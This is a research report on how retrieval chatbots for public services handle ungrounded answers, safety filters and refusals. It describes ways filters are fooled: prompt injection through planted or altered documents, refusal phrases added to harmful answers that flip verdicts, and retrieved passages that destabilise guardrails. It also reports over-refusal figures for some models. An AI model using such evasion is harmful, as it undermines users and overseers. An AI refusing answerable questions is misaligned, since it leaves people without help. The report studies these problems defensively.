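A probe uses the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads. Earlier probes needed access to the model that wrote the answer, so they did not work with models offered only as an online service. Rathmayr and colleagues instead used a separate open model, which reads the passages, the question and the finished answer without writing anything. The software averages that model's internal numbers over the words of the answer, and a simple formula, fitted on 15,090 human-marked answers, converts the average into a probability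 that the answer is ungrounded.

### Misses and false alarms on RAGTruth

The RAGTruth test set has 2,700 answers, and human annotators marked 943 of them (34.9%) as containing something unsupported. The best detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues trained missed 203 of these (21.5%) and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 answers with no marked errors (10%). This detector came from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable detector.

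When errors are rare, as they should be in a public service, a false alarm rate of 10% means that most flags are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are ungrounded, and the detector performs as it did on RAGTruth. It would catch about 157 of the ungrounded answers and miss about 43. It would also flag about 980 grounded answers, so roughly six out of seven flags would be wrong.

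Rathmayr and colleagues compared the methods on the same 2,700 answers. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen ungrounded answer as riskier than a randomly chosen grounded one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method, on the full test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LLM judge: four open models, asked directly | 0.418–0.728 |
| Trained classifier: LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.864 |
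| Probes on the same four open models | 0.879–0.894 |
| Best probe and LettuceDetect, scores averaged | 0.924 |

The probes ranked answers better than LettuceDetect, but LettuceDetect did better at the default cut-off, where a service has to decide yes or no. Averaging the two worked best because they make different mistakes. Performance dropped where errors were rare, as in the test on GPT-4's 450 answers alone, where the combination scored 0.872.

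The poor result for LLM judges is less general than it looks, because the open models were small (at most 14 billion parameters) and the researchers used one prompt without adjusting it. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for RAGTruth's three tasks (answering questions, summarising, and turning data into text). GPT-5.4-mini, with no special training, scored between 0.820 and 0.888. A small judge that the team had trained on labelled answers scored between 0.918 and 0.935 and beat the best probes on every task. A service with labelled examples of its own answers should therefore probably train a judge on them, while one without them would do better with a strong general model than a weak one.

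Even decent judges can disagree about the same text. Mulakkayala and colleagues had a model rewrite the claims that seemed unsupported in the 916 answers their detector had flagged. One judge found unsupported content in 65.2% of the rewritten answers, while another found it in 97.7%. The judges agreed that deleting the doubtful claims worked better than rewriting them, but deletion left only 64.3% of the text on average. Much of the deleted text was probably fine. Among the claims in these flagged answers that the researchers could match to human labels, only 40% of those that failed the check were really unsupported.

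### Errors in the answer key

All these results depend on RAGTruth's labels, which omit many errors. When other researchers reviewed 408 of the test answers, the number of spans marked as errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then re-examined 2,675 answers, nearly the whole test set, and found 1.68 times as many flawed answers as the original labels show. A language model first picked out 1,546 answers where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers independently reviewed each one.

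Some of the answers counted as false alarms above therefore contained real errors that the human labellers had overlooked, and some of those counted as correctly cleared were flawed. The detectors' true miss rates are probably higher than published. On the new labels, LettuceDetect found only 54.5% of the flawed answers, although 90.7% of its flags were correct. RT4CHART found 92.0%, and 78.1% of its flags were correct. With a stronger judge model, it found 99.2%, but only two-thirds of its flags were correct.

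The new labels may favour RT4CHART somewhat. Its developers made them, and they reviewed only the cases that a language model had flagged, plus a sample of 70 others. In that sample, they found the old labels more than 98% accurate. As a checker built on language models, RT4CHART might well detect the same kinds of error as the model that flagged the cases. Still, the tenfold increase in marked spans on the smaller set is too large for this bias to explain.

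Parchiev and colleagues tested such checks in a working system that used Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model, to answer questions about long chat histories. Without any checks, 20.2% of the answers were ungrounded. When GPT-5.4-mini first judged whether the retrieved text was sufficient, the share fell only to 17.6%. Checking the finished answer instead reduced it to 12.1%. Using both checks reduced it to 9.8%, but the system then declined to answer 35.9% of the questions, and about a fifth of the answers it did give were still wrong. Some of these wrong answers must have matched the retrieved text, because there were too few ungrounded answers to account for them all.

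### When someone plants or alters a document

A groundedness checker takes the retrieved passages as true. If someone changes a fee or phone number on an official page to a false one, the chatbot retrieves it, and the checker approves the answer because it matches the page. The altered text can also contain instructions meant for the model, which makes it a prompt injection. Retrieved text can also affect the verdicts of safety filters.

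Planting false information on the open web is easy. *AI Misinformation as a Cyber Risk* (2026), from the IT company Stripe OLT, describes a BBC investigation in which several AI systems repeated a deliberately false article within hours of its publication. GOV.UK Chat is much less exposed to this because pages from outside websites never enter its index. To plant false text there, an outsider would have to break into an editor's account or get an editor to publish it.

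Control over publishing does not protect against a dishonest employee, a stolen password or a typing error. Official sites also publish documents that outsiders wrote, such as responses to consultations. An editor who checks one of these for libel or personal data may not think to look for instructions to a language model. Leaving such documents out of the corpus is safer than relying on editors to catch these instructions, and few people would need a chatbot to quote the documents.

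Automatic indexing picks up mistakes in published pages as well as corrections. GDS's documentation describes no further human review between publication and the index, so a wrong fee can reach users as soon as the software has processed the page. Departments can lower the risk by having a second person approve changes to fees, deadlines and contact details. Recording which version of a passage each answer used would also help staff who discover a false page to find the answers that relied on it.

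## How reliable are the safety filters?

A safety filter, unlike a groundedness checker, judges whether a text is acceptable, whatever the sources contain. Filters mainly use fixed patterns, trained classifiers or prompted language models.

### Patterns, classifiers and prompts

The simplest filters are fixed patterns, which GOV.UK Chat uses to find email addresses and card numbers. They are predictable but work only on text with a standard format.

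A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built one for the local mix of languages, and government services can use it to check both questions and answers. According to *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI embedding model first turns the text into 3,072 numbers. A small network, trained on 26,207 texts, then converts these into an overall score for "unsafe" and scores for six types of harm, such as hateful or sexual content, all between 0 and 1. Some types have two levels of severity, and the severe level cannot score higher than the mild one. The network runs on an ordinary processor and takes less than two minutes to retrain, but adding a rule requires new labelled examples.

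A prompted language model receives written rules and the text to check, then writes a verdict. GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check and output filter both work this way. Staff can change a rule by rewriting a sentence, but every check requires a model call, and a small change in wording can also affect other verdicts. Some filters combine prompting with further training. Meta trained its Llama Guard language models further to classify text, and they still take a list of forbidden categories in the prompt.

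### How a score becomes a verdict

When a filter produces a score, the operator chooses a threshold and blocks everything that scores at or above it. GovTech's *Sentinel*, a service that was a proof of concept in May 2025, offers Singapore's agencies several filters, including a jailbreak detector, an off-topic detector and LionGuard. Each agency can adjust the thresholds.

Lowering the score at which a filter blocks text reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No setting removes both, because the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives examples. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a judgement that a developer specifies, here whether a text is harmful. A harmless question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88, while a question about shooting a local politician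 scored 0.47. Any threshold low enough to block the question about the politician would also block the one about judo.

The researchers placed Jev in front of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested the setup with 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but aren't.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers sent for review |
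|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| Input filter, threshold 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |
| Input filter with selective review, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Input filter with selective review, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 cut the number of harmless questions refused from 27 to 10, but raised the number of harmful ones answered from 17 to about 33. Nearly all of the increase came from the subtler harmful prompts. The blatant ones, from the AdvBench benchmark, scored 0.98 on average, so moderate changes to the threshold hardly affected them. A supplier that tests its filter only on blatant requests will therefore make the choice of threshold look easier than it is.

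GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check returns only a pass or a fail, so it has no threshold to adjust. To make it stricter or looser, staff have to reword the prompt or change the model, and they can't know how the change trades missed jailbreaks against false alarms until they test the new version.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Selective review is meant to improve the trade-off. In the original version, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's system blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 straight to the language model. For prompts in between, the model drafted an answer, which Jev scored without seeing the question. The system released the answer if it scored below 0.5.

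Reviewing the answer can let through a legitimate question that only sounds alarming. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the simple filter with a threshold of 0.50 blocked it, but under the review the answer scored 0.03 and reached the user. The review also wrongly blocked some questions that the simple filter would have allowed. A question about staging a massacre for a television show scored only 0.41, but the review blocked the answer because it scored 0.64.

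Jev blocked 13 of the 79 answers sent for review, including seven responses to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. That is a poor result for an extra check. At the original thresholds, selective review did worse than a simple input filter tuned to the same rate of false refusals. It did slightly better after retuning, but the researchers chose the new thresholds using the same prompts they used to measure the result.

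They then chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% false refusals, and tested them on the other 40%. Both systems answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14% of the harmless ones, and the best "selective" setting used no review. The test included only about 100 harmless prompts, so it doesn't prove that review is useless, but it does show that a threshold chosen to limit false refusals can exceed that limit on new prompts.

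The outcome measure is also rough. The study counted a harmful prompt as answered if Jev let the reply through and the reply contained none of 14 refusal phrases. When one of the researchers read 40 such replies from the unfiltered model, six were safe. The 73.2% in the table therefore overstates how often the model gave harmful help.

### When attacks are rare

XSTest's harmless questions are meant to confuse filters, so a public service should see a false alarm rate much lower than 10.8%. But as with groundedness checkers, even a low rate can make most flags wrong when real cases are rare.

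The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported 508 jailbreak attempts among 26,508 questions in the two GOV.UK Chat pilots. If each attempt was a single question, the other 26,000 were ordinary. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attempts and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary questions. Both rates are hypothetical because GDS has not published them for its own filter.

- Attempts caught: 508 × 0.95 ≈ 483
- Attempts missed: 508 − 483 = 25
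- Ordinary questions flagged: 26,000 × 0.02 = 520

Although the filter correctly passes 98% of ordinary questions, more than half of the 1,003 flags would be wrong. Staff who treated every flag as an attack would suspect more innocent people than attackers.

In the same hypothetical example, a higher threshold might reduce the catch rate to 90% and the false alarm rate to 0.5%. The filter would then flag 457 attempts and 130 ordinary questions, so about four out of five flags would be correct, but it would miss 51 attempts instead of 25. Whether that is better depends on what happens after a miss. The higher threshold is probably right if the worst likely result is a rude poem about a minister, but a chatbot that could change someone's benefit claim would need a lower one.

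GDS reports that its guardrails stopped every attempt to get past them. This is hard to assess because its post on the pilots does not say how the team counted attempts or how many ordinary questions the guardrails blocked. If the team found attempts mainly by looking at what the filters had flagged, the count might leave out attempts that fooled every filter.

### When the filter sees the retrieved passages

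The filters discussed so far judge a question or an answer by itself. In a retrieval system, a developer may run the filter on the full prompt, including the retrieved passages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) tests whether including the passages changes the filter's verdicts. It shouldn't, because a harmless encyclopedia passage does not make a harmful request any safer.

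In one study, researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used a keyword search to fetch the five best-matching English Wikipedia passages for each query. Five filters then judged each query twice, once alone and once with the passages. Three filters were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, prompted to act as filters. To test output filtering, the researchers had eight language models write 54,179 responses. The filters also judged each response twice, first with only the original query for context and then with the passages added.

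The main measure, the flip rate, is the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ. It can be calculated without correct labels, but it doesn't show which verdict was right. For input filters, the right verdict was easy to determine because all the queries were harmful. For output filters, the researchers checked a sample of 150 flips by hand.

Input verdicts flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, from about 3% to 24% depending on the filter. On average, 72% of each filter's flips went from right to wrong, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the Meta filters, was the least stable. Output verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases, and 64% of the flips in the sample were for the worse.

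A filter that was stable on inputs could be unstable on outputs, or the reverse. Gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter, with about 15% of its verdicts flipping. Llama Guard 4 showed the opposite pattern and was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs. An operator who wants to use one model for both would have to test it on each.

A single passage flipped many verdicts, and adding more, up to ten, usually changed the flip rate only slightly, so the amount of text doesn't seem to be the main cause. Random passages also flipped verdicts, though for most filters they flipped fewer than relevant passages did. Switching from keyword search to search by meaning reduced the flip rate but didn't eliminate the flips.

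The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 safe queries that filters often mistake for harmful ones. Input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but this time only a third of the flips were for the worse, while most corrected false alarms. The passages therefore seem to make input filters more likely to judge a query safe, which reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful queries through. Output filters did not show the same benefit. Of 50 hand-checked flips on responses to safe queries, 62% were for the worse.

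She and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to let the model reason longer before giving a verdict. For gpt-oss-120B, this lowered the flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model reached its text limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases, so the researchers left it out of the results.

The second remedy was a new prompt that told the filter to expect retrieved passages and ignore them. It reduced flips for three of the five input filters and all five output filters, but for four of the input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse. The passages still influenced the filters, just as training data still influences GOV.UK Chat despite its instruction to ignore that data.

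The study covers five filters and one encyclopedia, so its percentages may not apply to a stronger model reading government guidance. A simple way to avoid this kind of error is to withhold the passages from the filter. GOV.UK Chat's filters seem to work this way, so harmless guidance probably cannot change their verdicts.

A groundedness checker, however, needs the passages, so an operator who wants both protections should probably run them as separate checks. A single prompt would be cheaper, but it would expose the safety verdict to the passages again. The study did not test groundedness verdicts, so it is unclear how much irrelevant material disturbs them. Separate checks also leave a gap, since a filter that receives only the question cannot detect an instruction planted in a document.

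### Refusal phrases that mislead filters

Output filters can also misclassify a harmful answer because of its style. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added short refusal phrases to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. They tested nine filters and counted a failure whenever at least one of three phrases changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless".

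Adding certain phrases reversed the correct verdicts of WildGuard, an open filter from the Allen Institute for AI, on 37.7% of the harmful responses in one test set. The filter caught only about 67% of the responses without the phrases, so it lost more than half of its correct verdicts. Unrelated or neutral sentences in the same position reversed fewer than 1%, which rules out the possibility that any extra sentence has this effect.

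The probable cause is the training data. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 responses that refused a harmful request were labeled harmless, so the filter could have learned to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. Two filters trained on a different dataset, Aegis2, failed on only about 5% of the responses, roughly as often as with the neutral sentences. Aegis2 includes safe responses that explain a danger or suggest an alternative, as well as plain refusals.

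Feng and colleagues also reduced the error without retraining the whole filter, by identifying and suppressing a small set of internal components associated with it. Across seven filters, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while normal performance stayed broadly the same. This repair requires access to the filter's internals, so an agency that rents its filter as an online service would have to ask the supplier to do it.

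This weakness could affect a public service even without an attacker. For example, GOV.UK Chat can give a partial answer, which declines part of a request and answers the rest. If the answered part contained something harmful, a filter with this weakness would be more likely to let it through.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Published test results may overstate how well filters work because developers can train them on the same public prompt collections that others use for testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

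The two sets are not equally difficult, so the gap does not reflect familiarity alone. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to recognise. The public set also included 600 harmless prompts, which a lenient filter gets right without detecting anything, while the new set included only 10. Even so, Qwen3Guard's score on the new prompts is a serious failure, because it means the filter missed at least 86 of the 135 harmful ones.

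A filter whose accuracy drops only slightly on unfamiliar prompts may still be poor, because a filter that does badly on familiar prompts has less accuracy to lose. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was one of two filters that sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict. Ordinary code can contain that failure by blocking whenever the filter returns anything other than a recognised "safe" verdict.

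### Languages other than English

GOV.UK Chat supports only English. Big Issue reports that this could exclude people who speak English as a second language, who often need extra help with benefits. But users can type in other languages, so the filters have to check those messages too. Filters in Singapore need to handle several languages because residents use English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and often mix them in Singlish, the local form of English.

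Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built a benchmark for these languages called RabakBench. They started with 1,341 Singlish texts, some from local web forums and some that language models wrote to fool filters. They then used a language model to translate the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with people checking samples. The researchers scored 13 filters by F1, which falls with both misses and false alarms:

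F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is usually written on a scale of 0 to 100. A filter that catches 80 of 100 harmful texts and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones scores 160 / (160 + 20 + 20) = 0.8, or 80.

| Filter | F1 in Singlish | F1 in Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 46.8 |
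| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 83.3 |

A score near zero means that the filter missed almost every harmful text. Amazon's filter does not officially support Tamil, according to Tan and colleagues, so its result is more a reason for caution about using it for Tamil than a defect. An operator might not notice the problem, because a filter also flags nothing when there is no harmful text.

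The high scores of Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard show that they detect harm in Tamil, but not that they let harmless Tamil questions through. About 77% of the texts in RabakBench are harmful, so a filter that flagged every text would score about 87, higher than any filter in the table. That filter would be useless in a public service, where almost all questions are harmless.

Local expressions do cause false alarms. Most of the filters treated a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the metro track as a serious sign of self-harm, although Singaporeans commonly use it to express frustration. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a filter can also learn to give text a higher risk score merely because it isn't in the Latin alphabet, and its developers designed their multilingual training data to prevent this. A filter could therefore miss real threats in Tamil or block harmless questions about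 childcare.

Singapore's own filter, LionGuard 2, did well in Singlish but not in Tamil. Tan and colleagues reported F1 scores of 88.1 and 66.6 respectively on RabakBench. The benchmark's comparison with other suppliers' filters favours LionGuard somewhat, because GovTech helped build both the filter and the benchmark, and the same three language models labelled the texts for both. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, far above the 45.3 from public English data alone. Adding machine-translated Tamil made the results worse, perhaps because the translations lost some of the hostility or context of the originals.

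African languages show a similar pattern. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that every family of filters it tested scored highest in English, so English results overstated how well the filters would work in other languages.

The language models have improved more evenly across languages than the filters have. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, in ten languages. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe responses in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Bengali, was within one percentage point of the rate in widely used languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

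Those two studies measured the models' own refusals, so they don't show that a separate filter will work equally well. In a 2026 Singapore government exercise, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract confidential data from complete AI applications. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) lists inconsistent performance across languages among the initial findings. A service that accepts questions in Tamil therefore needs its filters tested in Tamil, with both ordinary and harmful questions.

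## When should the service refuse, and what do refusals cost?

A parent may get no answer for reasons other than a false alarm from a safety filter. A public chatbot can have at least six reasons to withhold an answer, and the most useful reply is different for each.

| Ground | Example | Better than a bare refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the service's scope | "Which pram should I buy?" | A line on what the service covers, and a link to someone who can help |
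| Unsafe | "How do I fake payslips for the earnings test?" | No help with the fraud, but a link to the real earnings rules |
| Political | "Is the government's childcare policy any good?" | The policy itself and official figures on it, without a verdict |
| Personal advice | "Should I go back to work now that my baby is nine months old?" | The support available in either case, and a human adviser |
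| Personal data in the question | A question that contains an email address | The same question with the address removed, ready to send |
| Insufficient evidence | "Does my council add anything to the free hours?" | An answer to the part the documents cover, and a link to the council |

GOV.UK Chat's single refusal message for drafts that break a rule cannot make these distinctions.

Some refusals also protect the operator more than the user. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), a study of chatbots for Portuguese public services, tested them on questions they should not answer, including discourteous and unethical ones. It gives the public body's reputation as a reason for the test. That concern is legitimate, but a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the researchers also needed their other test set, which contained questions that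 deserved an answer.

### When to ask the user

Evidence can be insufficient because the documents lack information or because the user has left something out. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The chatbot finds the correct rule, that employees qualify after two years of continuous service, and answers yes, but the user has been in the job for only 14 months. A better search would not have helped, because only the user knows how long they have worked there, so the chatbot should have asked. If no document covers the topic, the chatbot should abstain, because nothing the user adds will help.

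Baidya measures how incomplete a question is by counting the facts that an answer depends on:

incompleteness = missing facts / (known facts + missing facts)

Suppose the answer on free childcare depends on the country, the child's age, the parents' work and their income. If a parent mentions only the age and the work, the question's incompleteness is 2/4, or 0.5. The chatbot should answer when the value is near 0, ask for the missing facts when it is higher and the user could supply them, and abstain when the user could not. The formula gives every fact equal weight, although some matter more. If a parent in Glasgow left out only the country, the incompleteness would be just 0.25, but the whole answer would be wrong.

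In tests on four sets of questions, three retrieval systems of increasing sophistication recognised fewer than 14% of the cases where they should have abstained. A small model, Mistral-7B, recognised 58.1% after further training. Rewording the prompt also improved abstention in some of the experiments below, so Baidya's conclusion that only training can teach a model when not to answer is too strong.

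Clarifying questions also burden users. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) reports a survey and interviews with users of an American city's 311 chatbot, which takes requests such as rubbish collection. After describing a problem, users had to pick the matching category from a long list, often over several rounds. One asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" A clarifying question is worth the user's time only if different replies would lead to different answers, as "Which country do you live in?" would for a query about free childcare.

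### GOV.UK Chat's 88% answer rate

The Government Digital Service added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat and reported in March 2026 that the chatbot was answering 88% of in-scope questions. It plans to raise this figure.

The chatbot's partial answers presumably raise the answer rate, but they can lower the accuracy score. GDS's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and the answers they rate inaccurate often cover only part of the question. A team that cared only about the accuracy score would therefore have reason to replace partial answers with refusals, which would leave users worse off.

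The other 12% is hard to interpret because GDS has not published the reasons or the sample behind the figure. In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 88% comes from that review, about 160 questions went unanswered. The service may have been right not to answer some of these, because GOV.UK has no guidance on the point. In other cases, the search may have missed a relevant page, or a filter may have raised a false alarm. GDS also does not explain whether a clarifying question counts as an answer, or how it counts one that the user ignores.

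The answer rate covers only in-scope questions. If GDS relies on the router's labels to identify them, legitimate questions that the router wrongly labels as out of scope are left out, and the answer rate looks better than it is.

GDS also reports 90% accuracy. If both figures applied to the same questions, about 79% of people with an in-scope question would get a fully accurate answer, 9% would get an incomplete or wrong one, and 12% would get none. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records. GOV.UK Chat cannot offer this yet, but GDS is working on a way to hand users over to departmental staff within the same conversation.

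### Counting wrong answers and people turned away

Two measures describe the trade-off between answering and refusing:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose a service gives each draft a confidence score and releases only drafts that score above a threshold. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 legitimate questions.

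| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 950 | 700 |
| People turned away | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 95 | 28 |
| Coverage | 95% | 70% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 4% |

The higher threshold turns away 250 more people, of whom 67 would have received a wrong answer and 183 a correct one. It does less harm overall only if a wrong answer is more than about 3.7 (250/67) times as bad as a refusal. A wrong deadline that makes a parent lose a term of funded childcare is far more than 3.7 times as bad as a refusal that leads to ten minutes of searching on GOV.UK. But if someone would give up after a refusal and never claim, the refusal can do as much harm as a wrong answer.

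A service's error rate and refusal rate don't mean much separately, since a service can reduce its wrong answers to zero by refusing everything. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) tests language models on the kind of question people take to an advice service. It excludes abstentions from its accuracy scores, so those scores need to be read alongside the abstention rate. The benchmark does not count a disclaimer as an abstention, because GOV.UK also uses disclaimers. This seems right, because a parent who reads "The code lasts a year, but please check" has still received a wrong answer.

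*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tests a method that makes a model question itself before answering and reply "I don't know" if it fails the check. On short questions from Natural Questions, a public benchmark, GPT-5.5 answered everything without the check and got 41.0% wrong. With one version of the check, it answered 85.0% of the questions and got 34.9% of those wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the check led to 113 fewer wrong answers and 37 fewer right ones, and left 150 questions unanswered.

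That is a better trade-off than in the invented example, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong. The error rates may be a poor measure of GPT-5.5. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, scored slightly higher without the check, so the benchmark's answer key or marking probably limits the scores.

### Missing passages and misleading passages

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to ask it to in the prompt. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with three small models: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each question came with five passages. In one condition, the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer. In another, one passage contained a false answer, which Setiawan inserted by editing a correct passage, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's, and leaving the rest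 of the text unchanged. The right response in both conditions was to abstain.

When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered 1% or less of the questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the answer rate only to 37.8%. The instruction works less well on misleading evidence because it makes a model check whether the passages contain an answer, and false passages do.

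The instruction also cut the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3% even when all five passages supported the correct answer. Slightly less than half of the answers lost this way had been correct.

Setiawan also tried a conflict check, in which the model answers again from memory, without any passages, and the system abstains if the two answers differ. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also reduced the share of fully supported questions answered to 33.4%, partly because the models' memories were poor. A check that used a separate model to look for contradictions between the passages and the remembered answer was about as safe and answered more of the supported questions, though still only 54.7%.

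Comparing passages with the model's memory would be a particularly bad idea for a public service. When a department updates a fee, the new page conflicts with what the model learned in training, so the service would tend to refuse just when its page was most up to date. The service could also answer when it should refuse. The neglected charity page described earlier contains a clear answer, so an instruction to abstain would probably not stop the chatbot from repeating the old fee.

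These models are much weaker than those in GOV.UK Chat, and Setiawan did not test larger ones. But stronger models have struggled with missing evidence too. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on work-related requests from real company systems. For 227 of the requests, the retrieved documents were on topic but insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, correctly declining 42.7% of these, while Qwen3-30B declined 6.6%.

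Setiawan's small models had almost always abstained in this situation, probably because their task was simpler. They chose "answer" or "abstain" in a fixed format, and each question had one short answer. The company requests called for longer replies and included several other instructions about format and style, so a model could write a plausible response despite the missing information. Requests with explicit rules for handling evidence were only slightly more likely to get a correct refusal, and the improvement was statistically significant for just two of the 13 models. Such rules worked better when documents contradicted each other, helping every model notice the conflict.

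### Knowing the reason for a refusal

A chatbot can offer the right alternative only if it identifies why it cannot answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in more than 30 model variants. They took questions that models could answer and altered the question or the passages to create one of six problems: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle. If the alteration was slight, the model was supposed to answer anyway. Otherwise, it had to refuse and choose the right reason from a list.

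With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, refusing correctly 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. A refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure, so the models' overall refusal rates were higher than these scores. The wrong reason was often "missing information". In a public service, this mistake would turn users away when a clarifying question could have helped them.

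GPT-4o was extremely cautious in the single-document test. It failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. The questions it should have answered contained small flaws designed to provoke refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals would be lower for ordinary questions. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals generally made more wrong ones. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

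The same problem can occur with government documents that contain no deliberate flaws. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about 245 Korean regional policy reports, and ten of the questions had no answer in the reports. A plain retrieval system refused all ten but also refused about a fifth of the other 90, so it made nearly twice as many false refusals as correct ones.

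Their own system, MARO, uses several model calls to plan, search and check. It gave fuller answers, but its response to the unanswerable questions was often a hedge, meaning a statement that evidence was missing followed by related or speculative material. A hedge can resemble a good partial answer, but the documents don't support what follows that statement. An evaluation that counts only "answered" and "refused" will hide this problem. Khoeurn and colleagues counted hedges separately.

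### Does more searching help?

Letting a model search again when it has not found an answer usually improves accuracy on answerable questions, but it can make the model less likely to stop.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. These asked about the unknown future, contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

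Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, though one of them improved slightly. The effect on a well-chosen model may therefore be modest. Underspecified questions were the hardest, and models correctly abstained on 22.0% of them after search. These are the questions for which a public service most needs to ask for clarification.

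Correct abstention depended heavily on what the search returned. In six models, it was between 89% and 99% when all the relevant evidence indicated that the question had no answer, but below 20% when all of it seemed to support an answer. Evidence that a question has no answer was scarce, because people mostly write down what is known. Government publishers could help by stating limits explicitly, with sentences such as "There is no national scheme for this", so that the chatbot can find them. The benefit may be small, though. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this sort for each question, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points.

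Changing the prompt worked better. Telling the same six models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points. Examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4% but lowered accuracy slightly more.

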